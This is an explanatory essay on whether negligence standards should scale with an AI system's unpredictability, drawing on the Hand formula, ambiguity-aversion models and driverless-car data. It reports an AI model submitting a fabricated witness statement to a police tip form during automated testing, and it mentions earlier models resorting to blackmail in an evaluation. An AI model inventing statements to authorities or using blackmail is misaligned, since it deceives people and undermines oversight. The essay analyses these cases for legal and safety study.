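# Should the standard of care rise with an AI system's unpredictability?

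## Standards of care, and what it means for a system to be unpredictable

Tort law lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever caused the injury. Much of it depends on the standard of care, the level of precaution the law requires of someone whose activity puts others at risk. Drivers have to watch the road, and a company that sells ladders has to check that the rungs hold. Companies that develop artificial intelligence owe care too, but it is harder to say how much. Most modern AI systems get their behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, and they regularly do things their developers did not predict. It is disputed whether that unpredictability should, by itself, raise the amount of testing a developer must do before release.

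A case from 2026 shows the difficulty. On the night of 18 July, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) made the episode public in October. The company had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then carry them out, and one of those pages had a tip form about a homicide. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote in the form, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The page contained no description, as Anthropic itself pointed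 out and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) also reported.

The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay that the police called unacceptable. The company then switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the company was also changing how it trains its models. The police department wanted technology companies to take "all appropriate steps" to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, but it is unclear which steps were appropriate on 17 July, before anyone had seen a model do this.

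Anthropic had tested Haiku 4.5. Its *System Card* (2025) for the model describes the safety evaluations, which covered, among other things, how the model behaves when it works autonomously. heise reported in *Anthropic finds answer* that Haiku 4.5 and every Claude model since had earned a perfect score on an evaluation in which earlier models had resorted to blackmail. A perfect score on that evaluation does not rule out that a model will invent a witness statement.

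### Negligence, strict liability and the Hand formula

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to meet the standard of care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* lists four things an injured person ordinarily has to prove under American law: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law recognises the injury. In the Philadelphia case, a claim would probably fail on the last element because nobody suffered much. If detectives had believed the tip and arrested someone, a court would have to ask whether Anthropic owed that person a duty of care and whether a better instruction or an earlier test would have prevented the arrest. The hardest question would be whether leaving form submissions off the list was a breach.

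Breach depends heavily on foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated this kind of harm. Learned systems seem to make this difficult to establish. In *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021) ask how the people who build a system can be at fault for behaviour they could not reasonably have anticipated. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) offers one reply, that the individual outputs of today's systems are often unforeseeable but the type of output is generally foreseeable. Philadelphia fits that description fairly well. Nobody at Anthropic could have predicted the page, the street or the wording. But whoever wrote a list forbidding purchases and new accounts was already worried about a model doing unwanted things on strangers' websites, and a false statement in a form is not very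 far from that.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm however careful they were. American law applies this rule to commercial sellers of defective products. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason courts give is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured person. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but in principle doesn't have to prove that the seller was careless. American law also imposes strict liability for a small class of abnormally dangerous activities. Where strict liability applies, a court has less need to decide how much testing was enough.

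Under negligence, a court has to decide whether the defendant took enough care. Economists usually start with *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a barge, the *Anna C*, that broke loose from a pier in New York harbour in January 1944 and sank while its attendant was not on board. Hand (1947) reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this rule, known as the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent when B is less than P × L, the expected harm. If an accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening and would cost $2 million, the expected harm is $2,000, so the owner must take a $1,500 precaution that would prevent it but may skip a $3,000 one.

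Testing fits this scheme a little awkwardly because a test, unlike an attendant on a barge who can grab a rope, doesn't prevent an accident by itself. It counts as a precaution because the developer can act on the results by fixing the system, restricting it, warning users or not releasing it. Smart and colleagues give the example of an automated car that testing has shown to be reliable on paved roads and erratic on grass. Its maker can build it to stay on the pavement or, if the risk is small enough, warn the driver. They argue more broadly that developers have little direct control over what a complex system will do in a new situation but a great deal of control over how much they test it and how clearly they explain its limits. A missing test can therefore be a fault in its own right. They mention the fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, in which the sensors misclassified a truck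 as a cloud, and suggest that the tests should have included back-lit white objects.

A test prevents harm only if it catches the fault and the developer acts on the result. With the same $2,000 of expected harm, a $1,500 test that would catch the fault only half the time prevents at most $1,000 of it, so the formula does not require the test. If the developer would release the system whatever the result, even a thorough test prevents nothing. The Philadelphia case adds a complication, because the model sent the tip during what Bot Mutiny describes as an automated test. More testing of that sort on the live internet would have meant more visits to strangers' websites.

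### Five kinds of unpredictability

People use "unpredictable" for at least five different properties of a system, and can easily slip from one to another mid-argument.

A system is consistent if it gives the same result each time it is given the same task. An airline's chatbot is inconsistent if it grants a refund to one customer and refuses it to the next, who has the same ticket and typed the same words. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned off the deliberate randomness in language models wherever the settings allowed it. Outcomes still varied from run to run, for reasons such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server.

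A system may also be unpredictable because a small change in input can produce a large change in output. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a chatbot understands "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". Herbosch mentions image recognition that breaks down after a change to a few pixels, sometimes one that the human eye cannot see. Such a system might be perfectly consistent on each version of the input, but users do not know which version they are giving it.

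Some failures come without warning to either the system or the user. A translation app might translate nine lines of a medicine label correctly, then get the dose wrong in the tenth in the same confident tone. Good calibration helps. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its success rate. In a well-calibrated system, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" only for this family of properties, which is much narrower than what lawyers usually mean by the word.

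In other cases, nobody knows the overall failure rate. Suppose a new delivery robot has made forty trips without an accident. A robot that fails once in fifty trips would produce that record about 45% of the time (0.98 to the fortieth power), and one that fails once in fifty thousand would produce it almost always. Economists use the term "ambiguity" for uncertainty about the probability of harm itself, as distinct from a known chance of harm.

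Finally, a system may do a kind of thing that nobody had thought of. In South Korea in 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. Smart and colleagues suspect that the designers never considered people who sleep on floor mats. Herbosch describes another vacuum cleaner, which could meet its objective by ejecting dust and collecting it again. The false tip also belongs in this group, or on the edge of it, depending on how closely one thinks a forged witness statement resembles the items already on Anthropic's list. Running an existing test more times would be a poor way to find behaviour like this, because somebody must first think of the situation or come across it by chance.

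### Predictable in one way, unpredictable in another

A system can have one of these properties without another. A roulette wheel's results are inconsistent from spin to spin, but the casino knows its long-run odds exactly. The vacuum cleaner in South Korea is nearly the opposite case. Smart and colleagues stress that a robot's software is deterministic, so the same inputs always yield the same outputs, yet the vacuum cleaner took the sleeping woman by surprise. A chatbot can also be perfectly consistent while wrongly refusing every valid refund.

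Rabanser and colleagues found similar splits in real AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service, running each task five times. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, but their consistency remained low, and an agent that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Most models handled tool timeouts and error messages well, yet many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and does not always use the same one. The newest models tested date from mid-2026, and later ones may score differently.

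Warning of failure involves two separate abilities, reporting confidence that matches the overall success rate and telling successes from failures. A system that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives the user no clue about which fifth of its answers are wrong. On the general assistant tasks, models had not noticeably improved at telling their own successes from their failures, and some of the most recent models had got worse.

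This is a problem for any rule that treats "unpredictability" as one quantity. Observing a thousand more trips would remove much of the uncertainty about the delivery robot's accident rate. Similar testing of the translation app would do little for its users, because its average error rate may already be well known and they need to know which line is wrong.

### The question

Suppose two AI systems could each cause a $2 million accident. Long experience with system A puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000 a year. System B is new, and on the best available evidence its chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 19 in 10,000. The average is also 1 in 1,000, so the expected harm is $2,000 a year for both. Should the law require B's developer to do more testing before release than A's?

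The same question arises for the other kinds of unpredictability, where B is less consistent than A, more sensitive to wording, or more likely to do something nobody has thought of, but the expected harm is equal. In practice, an unpredictable system will often do more harm, because people cannot guard against what they do not foresee, and the Hand formula already requires more care in that case. The disagreement is about whether unpredictability calls for more care beyond what the formula requires for that extra harm. A rule that requires more testing as a system's unpredictability rises, even if the expected harm stays the same, is a scaled standard.

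There are five main answers:

- Only expected harm should set the standard, and unpredictability matters just so far as it changes the expected harm.
- Required testing should rise with uncertainty about the risk, so B's developer has to test more than A's.
- Developers should answer for unpredictability that they chose, for instance by releasing a less predictable system when a more predictable one would have done the job.
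- Developers of unpredictable systems should be strictly liable for the harm these cause, whatever testing they did.
- Serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has shown that it is likely (the precautionary principle), so developers of highly uncertain systems should have to show that these are safe enough before release.

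## The view that only expected harm should set the standard

The simplest reason to give unpredictability no weight of its own is that a broken leg is just as bad whether the accident was of a familiar kind or one that no engineer expected. People want developers to take care because accidents injure them, so the amount of care should depend on how likely and how severe the injuries are. If two systems will each hurt about ten people next year, neither calls for more precaution just because its developer cannot say how the injuries will happen.

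Safety budgets are also limited. Suppose a company has $1 million for testing. Spending it on a predictable system would prevent twenty injuries, and spending it on an unpredictable one would prevent twelve. A rule that requires the company to spend the money on the second system because it is unpredictable would leave eight more people injured, which is hard to justify to them.

Defenders of this view can agree that unpredictability often causes harm. For instance, warehouse staff cannot learn to avoid a forklift that swerves at random. But the Hand formula already includes the extra collisions, so adding a further margin for unpredictability would count them twice. If the forklift makes the staff anxious, that harm also belongs in L, the size of the loss. L should also reflect whether failures happen together. Cars running the same software can make the same mistake on the same day, and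 forty injuries that overwhelm one hospital are a larger loss than forty scattered ones.

Requiring extra care also makes sense only if that care can prevent harm. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, points out that no theory of negligence holds people liable for harm that greater care could not have prevented. Unpredictability can make harm more likely while leaving the developer less able to prevent it.

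California adopted language close to this view in SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Its findings call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A California Assembly committee analysis gives the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Neither passage treats unpredictability itself as a reason for more care. But the findings are weak evidence of what a court would require after an accident, because the law mostly obliges developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The word "foreseeable" also makes the phrase narrower than a pure expected-harm rule. If someone thinks a new model has a 1% chance of causing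 some disaster that nobody can yet describe, that chance counts toward expected harm but may not be a foreseeable risk.

### Risks that improve each person's prospects

The argument so far adds up harms across people, which many philosophers distrust. Many small benefits can then outweigh one person's death, even though they don't compensate the person who dies. An ethical version of the view avoids adding up harms across people by holding that a risk is acceptable if it improves each person's prospects beforehand, when nobody yet knows who will be harmed.

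Johann Frick defends a position of this kind in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Contractualism is the theory that an act is right only if one could justify it to each person it affects. Frick imagines a million children who will all die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would certainly save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. About a thousand children will die if doctors use the second vaccine. Frick thinks doctors may still use it, because it gives each child better prospects and they can therefore justify the choice to each of them.

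Nobody in this example can predict which children will die. If anything, that strengthens the case for the vaccine, since a doctor who knew the names of the thousand could not tell them that the vaccine was their best bet. Sophia Reibetanz had earlier argued, in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998), that when we know someone will suffer a harm, we should give that person's complaint full weight even if we don't yet know who it is. On that approach, the thousand deaths count as deaths, not as tiny risks spread over a million children. The two arguments differ on how to treat large risks to unknown people, but neither gives a reason to treat a surprising cause of death as worse than a familiar one.

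Frick's condition is stricter than the Hand formula in one respect, because it requires the risk to be a good bet for everybody. A delivery robot that protects a thousand customers and endangers ten warehouse workers might reduce total injuries, but it fails Frick's condition because it makes the workers' prospects worse.

### The comparison with human drivers

Driverless cars provide the best real-world evidence for the view. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. Waymo (2026) announced in September that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes. Its full data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, and the relative gap was wider for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone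 (0.01 against 0.21). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often, though by a smaller margin. The study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Suppose regulators made Waymo do more testing because its cars fail in stranger ways than people do, and this delayed 100 million miles of driving. If people drove those miles instead, at the average crash rate, Waymo's figures imply about 310 more injury crashes (3.10 per million miles, times 100). The extra testing would have to prevent at least that many to be worth the delay. On this argument, a rule that penalises strange failures can lead to many injuries even if it seems cautious.

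The comparison is less favourable when used as a legal standard. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones, whereas negligence law holds a driver to the standard of a reasonable person, who is sober and attentive. Waymo would find it hard to compare its crash rates with those of such drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The company also writes that its analysis does not aim to establish a reasonable level of safety, and that it decides whether a version is ready for release through a separate safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. Because the software keeps changing, the cars may also differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles, as Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT's AgeLab, warned in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Reimer considers human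 drivers a reasonable place to start, but thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they expand.

### The freeway closures

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless freeway operations, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides in every city that had them, and by the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in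 *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Waymo's strong safety record doesn't show that the regulator was merely punishing odd behaviour, because the human benchmark leaves out freeways. The absence of injuries doesn't show this either, since expected harm includes crashes that nearly happened, and a car at freeway speed among road workers could kill several people. To judge the ban by expected harm, one would want to compare Waymo's freeway crash rate with that of human drivers on the same roads, but the analysis doesn't include that comparison.

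By November, the problem was no surprise. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported a recall in June, after at least 13 cases of the cars driving into highway construction zones. Waymo had paused freeway rides, made changes and gradually resumed from late July, but its cars still drove into closures. Under the Hand formula, negligence depends on the precaution that someone left out, so a good overall record is no defence if an easy fix was available. A surgeon with the lowest death rate in the city is still negligent for leaving a sponge in a patient. California's restriction was also fairly narrow, since Waymo could keep carrying passengers on surface streets, where its record is strong. Before returning to the freeways, it must show that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

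The case of the road workers on Route 101 is a problem for the ethical version too. Waymo's cars have probably improved the prospects of a pedestrian in Phoenix, but someone placing cones on a freeway at night may be worse off. The pedestrian's gain doesn't make the cars a good bet for the worker. So Frick's condition gives some support to restricting the cars on freeways even if they reduce injuries overall.

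### A case where the less predictable system owes less

A simple example illustrates the main difficulty for the expected-harm view. Suppose two delivery robots each injure 10 people per million trips, at an average cost of $50,000 per injury, so injuries cost $0.50 per trip. The first robot fails only on wet ramps, and its developer can avoid them by using longer routes, which cost $0.05 per trip. The second may fail anywhere, and the only useful precaution is to slow it down everywhere, which costs $0.80 per trip in lost time. Assume that each precaution would prevent all the injuries.

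| Per trip | Fails on wet ramps | Fails anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Cost of the precaution | $0.05 | $0.80 |
| Does the Hand formula require it? | Yes | No |
| Harm left if the developer complies | $0 | $0.50 |
| What the developer pays | $0.05 | $0 |

So the developer of the less predictable robot owes less care. The robot still injures 10 people per million trips, but its developer pays neither for precautions nor, under negligence, for the injuries. If the two robots cost the same to build, negligence makes the worse one five cents a trip cheaper to run, which is awkward for a view that started from concern for victims.

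A defender of this view can accept the result. Slowing the second robot down would cost $80,000 for each injury prevented, while keeping the first off wet ramps costs $5,000. A general slowdown would cost $800,000 per million trips and prevent 10 injuries. If the aim is fewer injuries, that money would be better spent on hazards as cheap to avoid as wet ramps, where it would prevent 160.

 That seems right as far as it goes, although nothing ensures that the developer will spend the savings on anyone's safety.

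Raising the standard for the second robot might not even make the developer slow it down. If a court found the developer negligent, it could keep running the robot at the same speed and pay $0.50 per trip in damages, which is cheaper than spending $0.80 on compliance. The injured people would be compensated, but just as many people would be injured.

The view is weaker on compensation, which also matters. Selbst worries that AI may reduce the total number of injuries while the people it still injures lose the ability to recover in negligence. The second robot's victims are in that position. Defenders can answer that the standard of care is for deciding on precautions, and that insurance or some other scheme can compensate the injured. This is a fair answer where such a scheme exists. Strict liability could also compensate them, but Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial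 Intelligence*, prefers negligence for general-purpose AI models, partly because it takes more account of the models' benefits to third parties.

Ramakrishnan proposes changing what victims have to prove. If a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, or does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A defender of the expected-harm view can accept this because it doesn't change the standard of care. The proposal would help people who suspect that a developer skipped a cheap precaution but cannot find out which one. It would do little for the second robot's victims, because a jury that applied the Hand formula correctly would still find that the developer had taken enough care.

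Another reply is that the example gives the second developer too few options. Partial measures are usually available, and the formula requires any that cost less than the harm they prevent. If a remote operator could stop 30% of the accidents for $0.10 per trip, that would prevent $0.15 of harm, so the developer would have to hire one. The developer can also choose not to release the robot, and should do so if each trip is worth only $0.30 to everyone who benefits from it, because the robot would then do more harm than good. "Fails anywhere" may also just mean that nobody has found the pattern yet. Construction closures were presumably not a known weakness of Waymo's cars until the cars started driving into them. A test that finds such a pattern early can cut the cost of preventing the accidents from $0.80 to $0.05.

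The developer could also have used the first robot. If both robots do the same job and cost the same to build, switching costs $0.05 per trip and prevents $0.50 of harm, so the Hand formula requires the switch. This removes much of the paradox, but only if courts treat the choice of system as a precaution. American product liability law allows this. Selbst explains that, under one test, a design is defective if the maker passed over a reasonable, safer alternative. Where no safer robot exists, the paradox remains, and defenders have to say that the second robot's developer owes less care.

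All these replies rely on the figure of 10 injuries per million trips being correct. If it comes from a single test of a million trips, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 (a 95% confidence interval, calculated with the method Waymo uses for its crash rates). The expected harm would then be between $0.24 and $0.92 per trip. The $0.80 slowdown becomes worthwhile at 16 injuries per million trips, which is within the confidence interval. A court that used only the best estimate of $0.50 would excuse the developer from slowing the robot down, even though a second test might have shown that the slowdown was worthwhile.

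## The view that testing should rise with uncertainty about the risk

Nobody knew whether the delivery robot injured 5 or 18 people per million trips, so a second test would have been useful. If everyone had known that the rate was 10, they would have learned nothing from another million trips. This is the simplest argument for a scaled standard, and it applies even if nobody dislikes uncertainty.

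Suppose two AI systems could each cause a $10 million harm, and releasing either one would bring $120,000 in benefits. System A has a known 1% chance of causing the harm. System B's chance is either 0.1% or 1.9%, and on the evidence so far the two are equally likely. B's average chance is also 1%, so each system has an expected harm of $100,000 and an expected net benefit of $20,000.

Now suppose a test can reveal B's true rate. If the rate is 0.1%, the expected harm is $10,000, so the developer releases B for a net gain of $110,000. If the rate is 1.9%, the expected harm is $190,000, which is more than the release is worth, so the developer withholds B and the net gain is zero. The average of the two outcomes is $55,000, which is $35,000 more than B's expected value without the test, so the developer can justify paying up to $35,000 for it. Testing A is worth nothing, because the result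 could only confirm the 1% rate.

The further apart B's possible rates are, the more the test can be worth:

| Possible rates | Expected harm | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (system A) | $100,000 | $0 |
| 0.9% or 1.1% | $90,000 or $110,000 | $0 |
| 0.5% or 1.5% | $50,000 or $150,000 | $15,000 |
| 0.1% or 1.9% | $10,000 or $190,000 | $35,000 |

The second row has some uncertainty, but the test is still worth nothing because the developer should release the system whatever the result. A test has value only if some possible result would change a decision. If releasing B were worth $200,000, the developer should release it even at a risk of 1.9%, and the test's value would fall from $35,000 to zero.

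Someone who thinks that only expected harm matters can accept all of this. Without the test, B's expected harm is $100,000. With it, the expected harm is $5,000, because half the time the developer releases the good version and half the time it releases nothing. The test prevents $95,000 of expected harm but also eliminates $60,000 of expected benefits, so under the Hand formula, the developer should run it if it costs less than $35,000. Two systems can have the same expected harm and still warrant different amounts of testing, because testing prevents more harm in one than in the other.

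Real tests sometimes give wrong results, and telling a low failure rate from a slightly higher one can take many runs. The test would be worth $28,000 if it missed the bad version 20% of the time, and $17,000 if it also rejected the good version 20% of the time. The argument also applies only to some kinds of unpredictability. A roulette wheel is unpredictable, but its odds are already known, as with system A, so measuring them again would waste money.

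### Learning from use

People can also learn about a risk by releasing the system and watching what happens. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, criticise the FDA, the US drug regulator, for being too averse to ambiguous risks. They argue that when two risks have the same expected size, a regulator that can learn over time should prefer the ambiguous one.

Suppose the figures for A and B apply to each year of use, and one year of use reveals B's rate. Over two years, A is worth $40,000. B is worth $20,000 in the first year and $55,000 in the second, because by then the developer knows whether to withdraw it. B's total is $75,000, and it is worth more than A because its risk is uncertain. Testing B before release would still add $35,000 by keeping the bad version off the market in the first year. If nobody could learn from use, the same test would add $70,000 over the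 two years, so the chance to learn from use halves the value of testing before release.

The argument depends on being able to withdraw the system. A company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The argument also depends on how bad the harm is. Randall's *Ambiguity, learning opportunities and risk-neutral regulation* studied decisions in which crossing a threshold brings a penalty, and found no reason to seek out ambiguity for its own sake. The chance to learn could justify riskier decisions, but this effect shrank and then disappeared as the penalties grew. The same happens with A and B. If the harm is $15 million, A is not worth releasing, but two years of B are still worth $22,500. If the harm is $20 million, the first year of B costs more than the second can recover.

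There is also a question of fairness, since the people injured in the first year pay for a lesson that mostly benefits others.

### Ellsberg's urn

So far, B's uncertainty has mattered only because somebody could do something about it. But many people dislike unknown odds even when they can do nothing about them. The standard illustration is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives a version in which an urn contains 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions.

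Suppose you can choose between winning $10 if the next ball is black and winning $10 if it is red. Many people bet on black. You are then offered the same prize for a bet on "black or yellow" or a bet on "red or yellow". Many of the same people now choose "red or yellow", because they know there are exactly 80 such balls. No set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the opposite, but adding yellow to both bets cannot change which is more likely.

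People who choose this way are ambiguity averse, meaning they prefer known chances to unknown ones. They would rather live near system A than system B, even though the average risk is the same. If the law should respect that preference, then B, unlike A, burdens its neighbours before any accident happens.

It is less clear how people feel about accidents whose odds are unknown. *Ambiguity and Accident Law* (Chakravarty and Kelsey, 2016) reports that most people in experiments avoid unknown odds but a minority seek them out. Seeking them out is most common when people face losses and when the event is very unlikely, both of which are usually true of accidents.

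### Franzoni's model of the best standard

Franzoni (2015), in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, works out what ambiguity aversion would mean for the standard of care. Under negligence, a developer who meets the standard pays no damages, so the victim bears the loss and the uncertainty that goes with it. Franzoni therefore adds the victim's dislike of uncertainty to the cost of accidents. Using the letters of the Hand formula, the total cost is:

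x + P·L + ½ρ·P(1 − P)·L² + ½θ·V·L²

Here x is what the developer spends on care, P is the average of the victim's beliefs about the probability of harm, and L is the loss. The third term is the cost of ordinary risk, like that of a coin toss, and ρ measures how much the victim dislikes it. The last term is the cost of ambiguity, where V is the variance of the victim's beliefs about the probability and θ measures how much the victim dislikes ambiguity. For system A, V is zero. For B, V is 0.009², or 0.000081, because each of its possible rates is 0.9 percentage points from the average.

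The best standard is the level of x that makes the total as small as possible. At that level, spending one more dollar on care saves exactly one dollar elsewhere. Taking the derivative with respect to x and setting it to zero gives:

1 = −P′·L − ½ρ·(1 − 2P)·P′·L² − ½θ·V′·L²

P′ and V′ are the changes in P and V from one more dollar of care. The first term on the right is the expected harm that dollar prevents, as in the Hand formula. The second is the relief from ordinary risk, and the third is the relief from ambiguity. If care narrows the victim's beliefs, V′ is negative and the third term adds to the benefit of care, and it adds more the more ambiguity averse the victim is. If care widens the beliefs, the third term reduces that benefit.

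So the best standard rises with the victim's ambiguity aversion if and only if care reduces the variance of the victim's beliefs. The published version, *Liability Law under Scientific Uncertainty* (Franzoni 2017), states this condition as a requirement that the safest precautions also be the most reliable. Someone who lives near system B might hate not knowing the risk, but if no precaution would make the risk clearer, their dislike is no reason to raise the standard.

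The model also bears on who should pay. Franzoni finds that strict liability does better than negligence when the injurer dislikes uncertainty less than the victim and can estimate the probability more precisely, which may often be true of a large company. Negligence does better when the harm is spread thinly over many people, because each bears only a small part of the uncertainty.

### Applying the model to tests and safeguards

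Testing seems to meet Franzoni's condition easily, since the point of a test is to narrow people's beliefs about the risk. A particular result can widen them, as when a developer who was confident of a low failure rate discovers a bizarre failure and becomes unsure what the rate is. But if people update their beliefs by the rules of probability, a test cannot widen them on average.

Franzoni, however, assumes that nobody can resolve the uncertainty. In the model, developers choose among precautions whose effects are more or less certain, and they do not learn anything as they go. It is natural to extend the result to tests that could change a decision. The value of information is already a reason to run such tests, and ambiguity aversion might justify spending somewhat more on them.

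Testing is harder to justify when it would not change the developer's decision. Suppose again that releasing B is worth $200,000, so the developer should release it at either rate. The only reason to test is then to resolve the neighbours' uncertainty. Half the time, they would learn that their risk is 1.9%, nearly twice what they had assumed, and the developer would release B anyway. Unless the neighbours could use the result to protect themselves, it is hard to see why the law should make anyone pay for the test.

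Safeguards can increase or reduce uncertainty about the failure rate. One that halves B's failure rate, whatever it is, leaves possible rates of 0.05% and 0.95%. The average falls by half and V falls by three quarters, so an ambiguity-averse victim has two reasons to want the safeguard.

But suppose an online pharmacy uses a chatbot with a hand-written list of forbidden answers, and each customer has a known 1% chance per year of a $1,000 injury from bad advice. The pharmacy could replace the list with a learned filter, which would make the chance either zero or 1.6%, with equal probability. The average chance would fall to 0.8%, saving each customer $2 a year in expected harm. But V would rise from zero to 0.000064, and the cost of ambiguity would rise by 32θ dollars per customer. Leaving ordinary risk aside, the old list is better under the model if θ is greater than 1/16. Franzoni accepts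 that if victims are averse enough to ambiguity, the law should discourage precautions that are safer on average but less reliable.

Keeping the old list would respect people's preferences, but if the pharmacy has 100,000 customers, it would also mean an average of 200 more injuries a year than installing the untested filter. Testing the filter first is better than either choice. The pharmacy could then install the filter only if it works and otherwise keep the list, which would reduce the average to 500 injuries a year, compared with 800 for the untested filter and 1,000 for the list.

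### Large losses and unforeseen harms

Franzoni's formula is a local approximation that is accurate only for small losses. It may be reasonable for a dented car, but its results for a disaster are meaningless. Franzoni cites estimates of ρ that economists obtained from people's choices of car insurance, and the lowest is 0.002. With that value, the formula puts the cost of ordinary risk at $990 million for a 1% chance of losing $10 million, which is 99 times the loss itself and more than anyone would pay.

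The formula can even count a reduction in risk against a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard would cut B's rate to zero if the rate was 0.1% but do nothing if it was 1.9%. The average falls from 1% to 0.95%, but V rises slightly because the two possibilities are further apart. With a large enough θ, the formula rejects the safeguard, although it cannot raise the victim's risk in either case. The error comes from the formula's approximation of the full model of ambiguity aversion, which would not reject the safeguard.

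The model also leaves out harms that nobody foresaw. Franzoni assumes that the beliefs of developers and victims are correct on average, and explicitly excludes risks that science could not have known about. The designers of the robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea probably had no belief about the chance of such an accident, so there was no belief whose variance could be measured.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2019), in *Tort Liability and Unawareness*, study this problem separately. They define unawareness as failing to think of a possible act or consequence, or failing to see that one could lead to the other. In their model, the first lawsuit makes everybody aware of the new danger under either liability rule. Under negligence, the court also has to announce how much care the danger requires, and other injurers can infer from this something about how likely the danger is. Under strict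 liability, they would have to work that out for themselves. For instance, if a false police tip led to a wrongful arrest, every AI developer might learn from a negligence ruling how carefully to restrict the use of web forms. This is a good reason to raise the standard after the first accident, but doing so does little for the person harmed in that accident.

### How developers react to ambiguity

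Developers may also misjudge uncertain risks, in which case the law might need to correct their errors. Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, finds that an optimistic injurer takes less care as ambiguity grows, while a pessimistic one takes more.

The model assumes that people do not fully trust their own probability estimates. Suppose a developer's best estimate is a 1% chance of an accident, but it gives that estimate only 70% of the weight in its decisions. An extreme optimist gives the remaining 30% to the best outcome, no accident, and behaves as if the chance were 0.7%. An extreme pessimist gives the 30% to the worst outcome, an accident, and behaves as if the chance were 30.7%. If the estimate gets only 40% of the weight, the optimist behaves as if the chance were 0.4%. This is worrying for a new AI system, because the optimist would take less care when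 testing might be most valuable.

Chakravarty and Kelsey extend this model to accidents that the victim can also help to prevent. Under strict liability, pessimistic injurers take too much care and optimistic ones too little. Negligence is less affected by these attitudes, because an injurer who falls even slightly short of the standard pays for the whole loss. In one of their examples, where the chance of an accident is 25%, even an extreme optimist meets the standard unless it gives its own estimate less than about 6% of the weight.

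They also consider setting a higher standard for the injurer, but victims may respond by taking less care, so the overall effect could go either way. For harms that depend on things a court cannot observe, such as the quality of the cement in an oil well, they propose combining negligence with punitive damages when the loss is unusually large. An ambiguity-averse injurer would worry about these damages more than their probability warrants, and so would take more care. To set the damages, the court must know how ambiguity averse the injurer is, which they admit may not be straightforward.

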